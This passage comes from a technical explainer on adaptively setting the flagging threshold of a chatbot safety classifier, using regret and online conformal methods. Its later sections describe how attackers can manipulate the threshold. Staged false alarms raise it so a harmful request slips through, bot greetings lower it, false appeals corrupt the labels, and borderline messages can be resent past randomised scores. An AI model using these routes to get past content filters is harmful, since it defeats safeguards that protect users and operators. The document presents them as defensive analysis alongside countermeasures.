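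Skalse and colleagues tested the method on safety prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset. Their classifier sorted prompts into a safe class and 13 types of risk, and the method returned a set of possible classes for each prompt. The classifier's accuracy fell from 79% to 59% on prompts rewritten to evade safeguards. With 64 candidate thresholds, the sets contained the right class for 72% of these prompts and held about three classes on average. The theorem guaranteed only about 48%, under the assumption that the opponent fixes all the prompts in advance.

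### Scores that keep some randomness

Two conditions limit regret without a grid. One restricts how precisely an opponent can choose each input. In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) let the opponent choose a distribution for each input, based on everything that has happened so far, and the input is then drawn from it at random. The distribution must be σ-smooth, meaning that no region is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. With σ = 0.01, an opponent can confine a score to an interval of length 0.01 but not to a shorter one.

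For a family with VC dimension d, regret is then of order √(Td ln(T/(dσ))), ignoring smaller terms, and for some families no method can do much better. A single threshold has d = 1, so with a million inputs and σ = 0.01, the bound is of the same order as for a grid of 100 million candidates. In a grid that fine, each input has at most a one in a million chance of falling between two given neighbours, so the best threshold on the grid does almost as well as the best threshold overall.

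Haghtalab and colleagues show that an opponent who reacts to earlier inputs is still very unlikely to put many scores into one gap. The opponent's scores almost certainly all belong to a larger set of independent uniform draws, with roughly 1/σ draws per input. When they do, each gap contains at least as many uniform draws as opponent's scores.

Text scores don't meet this condition on their own. The words determine the score, so someone who sends the same message twice gets the same score twice, which violates the condition for any σ above zero. Saturated classifiers violate it even without an opponent. The operator could enforce it by adding a random number between −0.005 and 0.005 to every score, but users could then resend a borderline message until it passes, as they could if ties were broken at random.

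The other condition, dispersion, concerns the inputs that actually arrive. Balcan introduced it with Travis Dick and Ellen Vitercik in 2018. An input's decision point is the threshold at which its loss jumps, which for a yes/no decision is simply its score. A sequence is (w, k)-dispersed if no interval reaching w to either side of its centre contains decision points from more than k inputs. An algorithm that spreads its weights over the whole continuum then has regret of order

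√(T ln(1/w)) + k

for scores and losses between 0 and 1. The proof relies on the neighbours of the best threshold. Any threshold within w of it disagrees with it on at most k inputs, so the algorithm can do well by landing anywhere nearby. For the same reason, only the area around the best threshold has to be dispersed.

Text scores may well satisfy this condition. If the 1,000 highest-scoring exchanges of a day are spread evenly between 0.90 and 1.00, about 20 of them lie within 0.001 of any threshold in that range. The first term of the bound is about 2,600 for a million inputs, so k hardly matters. Saturation is a problem only if the best threshold is close to the tied scores. Evasion is a bigger problem because it makes scores cluster at the threshold in use. An operator can check past traffic by counting scores, but a future opponent could behave differently. In practice, using a grid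 fixed in advance is simpler than relying on either condition.

### Tracking the false-positive rate

Low regret doesn't cap the false-positive rate, because the threshold with the lowest total loss may still produce more false positives than the limit allows. Yang, Kim and Park (2026) make the same point about prediction sets in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*. They had to design a special loss function to turn a regret bound into a bound on the error rate.

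Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, aim at the error rate directly. Their method adjusts the target level of a conformal predictor after every label. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, analyse a version that moves the threshold itself. For false positives, the operator updates the threshold q after every labelled harmless input:

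new q = q + η(e − α)

Here e is 1 if the input was a false alarm and 0 if it passed, α is the target rate, and η is the step size. With α = 0.1% and η = 0.01, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.00999 and a correct pass lowers it by 0.00001. It takes 999 correct passes to cancel one false alarm, which matches the target rate of one false alarm in 1,000.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T labelled harmless inputs, the threshold has moved by η times the sum of all the terms e − α. Dividing by ηT gives

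average false-positive rate − α = (final q − initial q) / (ηT)

Once the threshold reaches 1, no score exceeds it, so there are no false alarms and it can only fall. Below 0, the classifier flags everything, so the threshold can only rise. The threshold therefore stays within a range of width 1 + η, and the average false-alarm rate over T labelled harmless inputs differs from its target by at most (1 + η)/(ηT), or roughly 1/(ηT). With η = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 percentage points after 100,000 inputs and 0.01 points after a million.

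Reviewers already read the flagged exchanges, and the operator can treat every unflagged exchange as harmless, which is wrong at most 100 times in a million. Reviewers therefore don't have to label a million exchanges for this.

Gibbs and Candès tested their method on forecasts of stock-market volatility, with a target error rate of 10%. On four stocks, the error rate over two-year periods stayed about as close to the target as it would if errors were random and independent. With a fixed setting, the error rate strayed much further, for example on Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 financial crisis. They chose these four from 12 stocks because the fixed setting had clearly failed on them, but their method did well on all 12.

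### Smaller steps and rarer corrections

A constant step keeps the threshold moving even when traffic is stable. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with independent inputs and a fixed classifier, the threshold will reach both extremes, flagging everything and flagging nothing, infinitely often. It may take longer than any system's lifetime to reach the point of flagging everything, because with the steps above, falling from 0.5 to 0 would take 50,000 harmless inputs in a row without a false alarm. The threshold can more easily rise high enough to flag nothing, since six false alarms in quick succession would lift it from 0.95 to above every score.

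When traffic is stable, shrinking the steps over time lets the threshold settle at the value that gives exactly the target rate. A step of t^(−0.6) after t inputs achieves this, provided that scores are independent and continuous and only one threshold gives the target rate. The guarantee for arbitrary traffic becomes weaker, though. After a million inputs, the gap between the actual and target rates could be 0.8 percentage points, about 80 times as wide as with a constant step of 0.01. The operator can return to larger steps after a sudden change in traffic, but each return widens the possible gap.

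In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) study how much stability an operator must give up to enforce that coverage. Their method uses an ordinary conformal threshold computed from all past scores and overrides it only when the running total of errors is about to leave a band around its target. They prove that the operator gives up almost no stability when the band's width grows at least as fast as √T. A narrower band forces frequent overrides even when traffic is stable and the operator knows the right threshold.

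In the running example, with stable traffic at the 0.1% limit, the number of false alarms in a day has a standard deviation of about 32. A band of 0.5√T allows 500 either way after a million inputs, so chance alone would practically never trigger an override. A band of 0.5T^0.3 would allow only about 32, so chance alone would trigger overrides repeatedly.

Gui and colleagues' simulations with independent data are consistent with this. Over 250,000 steps, a wide band barely changed the ordinary threshold. Although both methods had the same long-run guarantee, the shrinking-step method deviated more from the ideal threshold than the band method did.

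A safety operator should leave out the lower half of the band because it would flag harmless messages to bring the average up to its target. The operator should also be careful with the upper half, because the override stops the classifier from flagging anything.

### What the average can hide

The summing argument works for any stretch of inputs, so with η = 0.01 no stretch can exceed its target by more than 101 false alarms. An hour of the chatbot's traffic has a target of 42, so it could contain anywhere from none to 143.

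The proof doesn't require high scores to indicate harm, so its guarantee on false positives doesn't limit misses. An operator who ignored the scores and flagged every thousandth exchange would also have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but would miss 99.9% of harmful exchanges. The operator could instead apply the rule to harmful inputs, lowering the threshold after a miss and raising it slightly after a catch. But one threshold can't follow both a false-positive target and a miss-rate target. Even if reviewers found all 100 harmful exchanges every day, it would take 100 days to guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of its target.

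**Late labels** weaken the guarantee in proportion to the delay. If D harmless inputs arrive before the operator applies a label, the possible excess rises from 101 false alarms to 101 + D, and D is about 42,000 for an hour's delay. Counting passes immediately but false alarms only after review is worse, because the threshold could then fall by 0.42 in an hour. One remedy is to treat each flag as a false alarm immediately and reverse the update if a reviewer finds the exchange harmful.

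Selective labels can disable the classifier. If the operator updates only on exchanges that reviewers have read, and reviewers read only flagged ones, every labelled harmless input is a false alarm, so each update raises the threshold. After about 100 updates at most, the classifier flags nothing, reviewers have nothing to label, and the threshold stays where it is. Counting unflagged exchanges as passes prevents this. Yang and colleagues study a similar restriction, in which the system receives the true label only when its prediction set contains it. They infer part of the missing feedback from the order of the thresholds. For example, an input flagged at one threshold would also be flagged at every lower one.

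### Users who want the threshold moved

The guarantee on the average false-positive rate holds for any sequence of inputs, including one that an attacker designs to move the threshold. It does not stop the attacker from getting a harmful request through. The attacker can first send harmless messages that score high, such as chemistry homework or crime fiction. With η = 0.01, about ten false alarms raise the threshold by 0.10. The threshold then takes 10,000 harmless exchanges, or about 14 minutes of the chatbot's traffic, to return to its old value. In the meantime, a harmful request that scores just above the old threshold can pass.

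Smaller steps make this harder but weaken the guarantee by the same factor:

| Step η | Guaranteed gap after a million harmless inputs | False alarms that raise the threshold by 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 points | about 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 points | about 100 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 points | about 1,000 |

The two columns are linked because the guarantee depends on the threshold being able to cross its whole range after about 1/η excess false alarms. False alarms that someone causes deliberately can therefore move the threshold as quickly as those that occur naturally.

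An attacker can also push the threshold down. Suppose automated accounts send a million greetings a day, doubling the harmless traffic. None of the greetings triggers a false alarm, so the rule keeps the overall false-positive rate at 0.1% by lowering the threshold until the rate for everyone else's messages is 0.2%.

False labels have a similar effect. If the operator accepts users' appeals as labels, people whose harmful requests were rightly blocked can claim the blocks were false alarms and raise the threshold. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026) show in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* that noise or deliberate manipulation of the error signal can severely degrade the long-run guarantee. They propose filtering out implausible signals and compensating for corrupted ones, and report much better calibration on real datasets. For a chatbot, the more basic precaution is to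 update only on labels from the operator's own reviewers.

### Limits and fallback rules

An operator can get some of the benefit of automatic updates at lower risk by restricting when and how far they move the threshold:

1. **Start from a tested threshold.** The operator sets the threshold each day by the rank rule and lets the automatic rule raise it only when the day's false alarms exceed their target by a wide margin, such as 500. Ten staged false alarms then have no effect.
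2. **Set a ceiling.** The highest threshold that passed the latest miss test is a natural choice. If the day starts at 0.90 and the ceiling is 0.93, no attacker can raise the threshold by more than 0.03.
3. **Limit each account's influence.** If each account can contribute at most one false alarm a day to the running total, an attacker needs hundreds of accounts instead of hundreds of messages. The same applies to passes, which stops a few automated accounts from dragging the average down.
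4. **Freeze updates when the labels look unreliable.** Reasons include a backlog of more than an hour in reviewing flags, a sudden change in the share of flags that are correct, or false alarms that come mostly from new accounts. The operator then returns to the last tested threshold, not the last one in use, which an attacker may already have moved.

The long-run guarantee doesn't hold with either the ceiling or the freeze, because its proof requires that the threshold can rise until the classifier flags nothing. If a new trend in harmless messages tripled the false-positive rate at the ceiling, reviewers would get about 3,000 false alarms a day. The operator would have to add reviewers or improve the classifier, since raising the threshold further would exceed the limit on misses.
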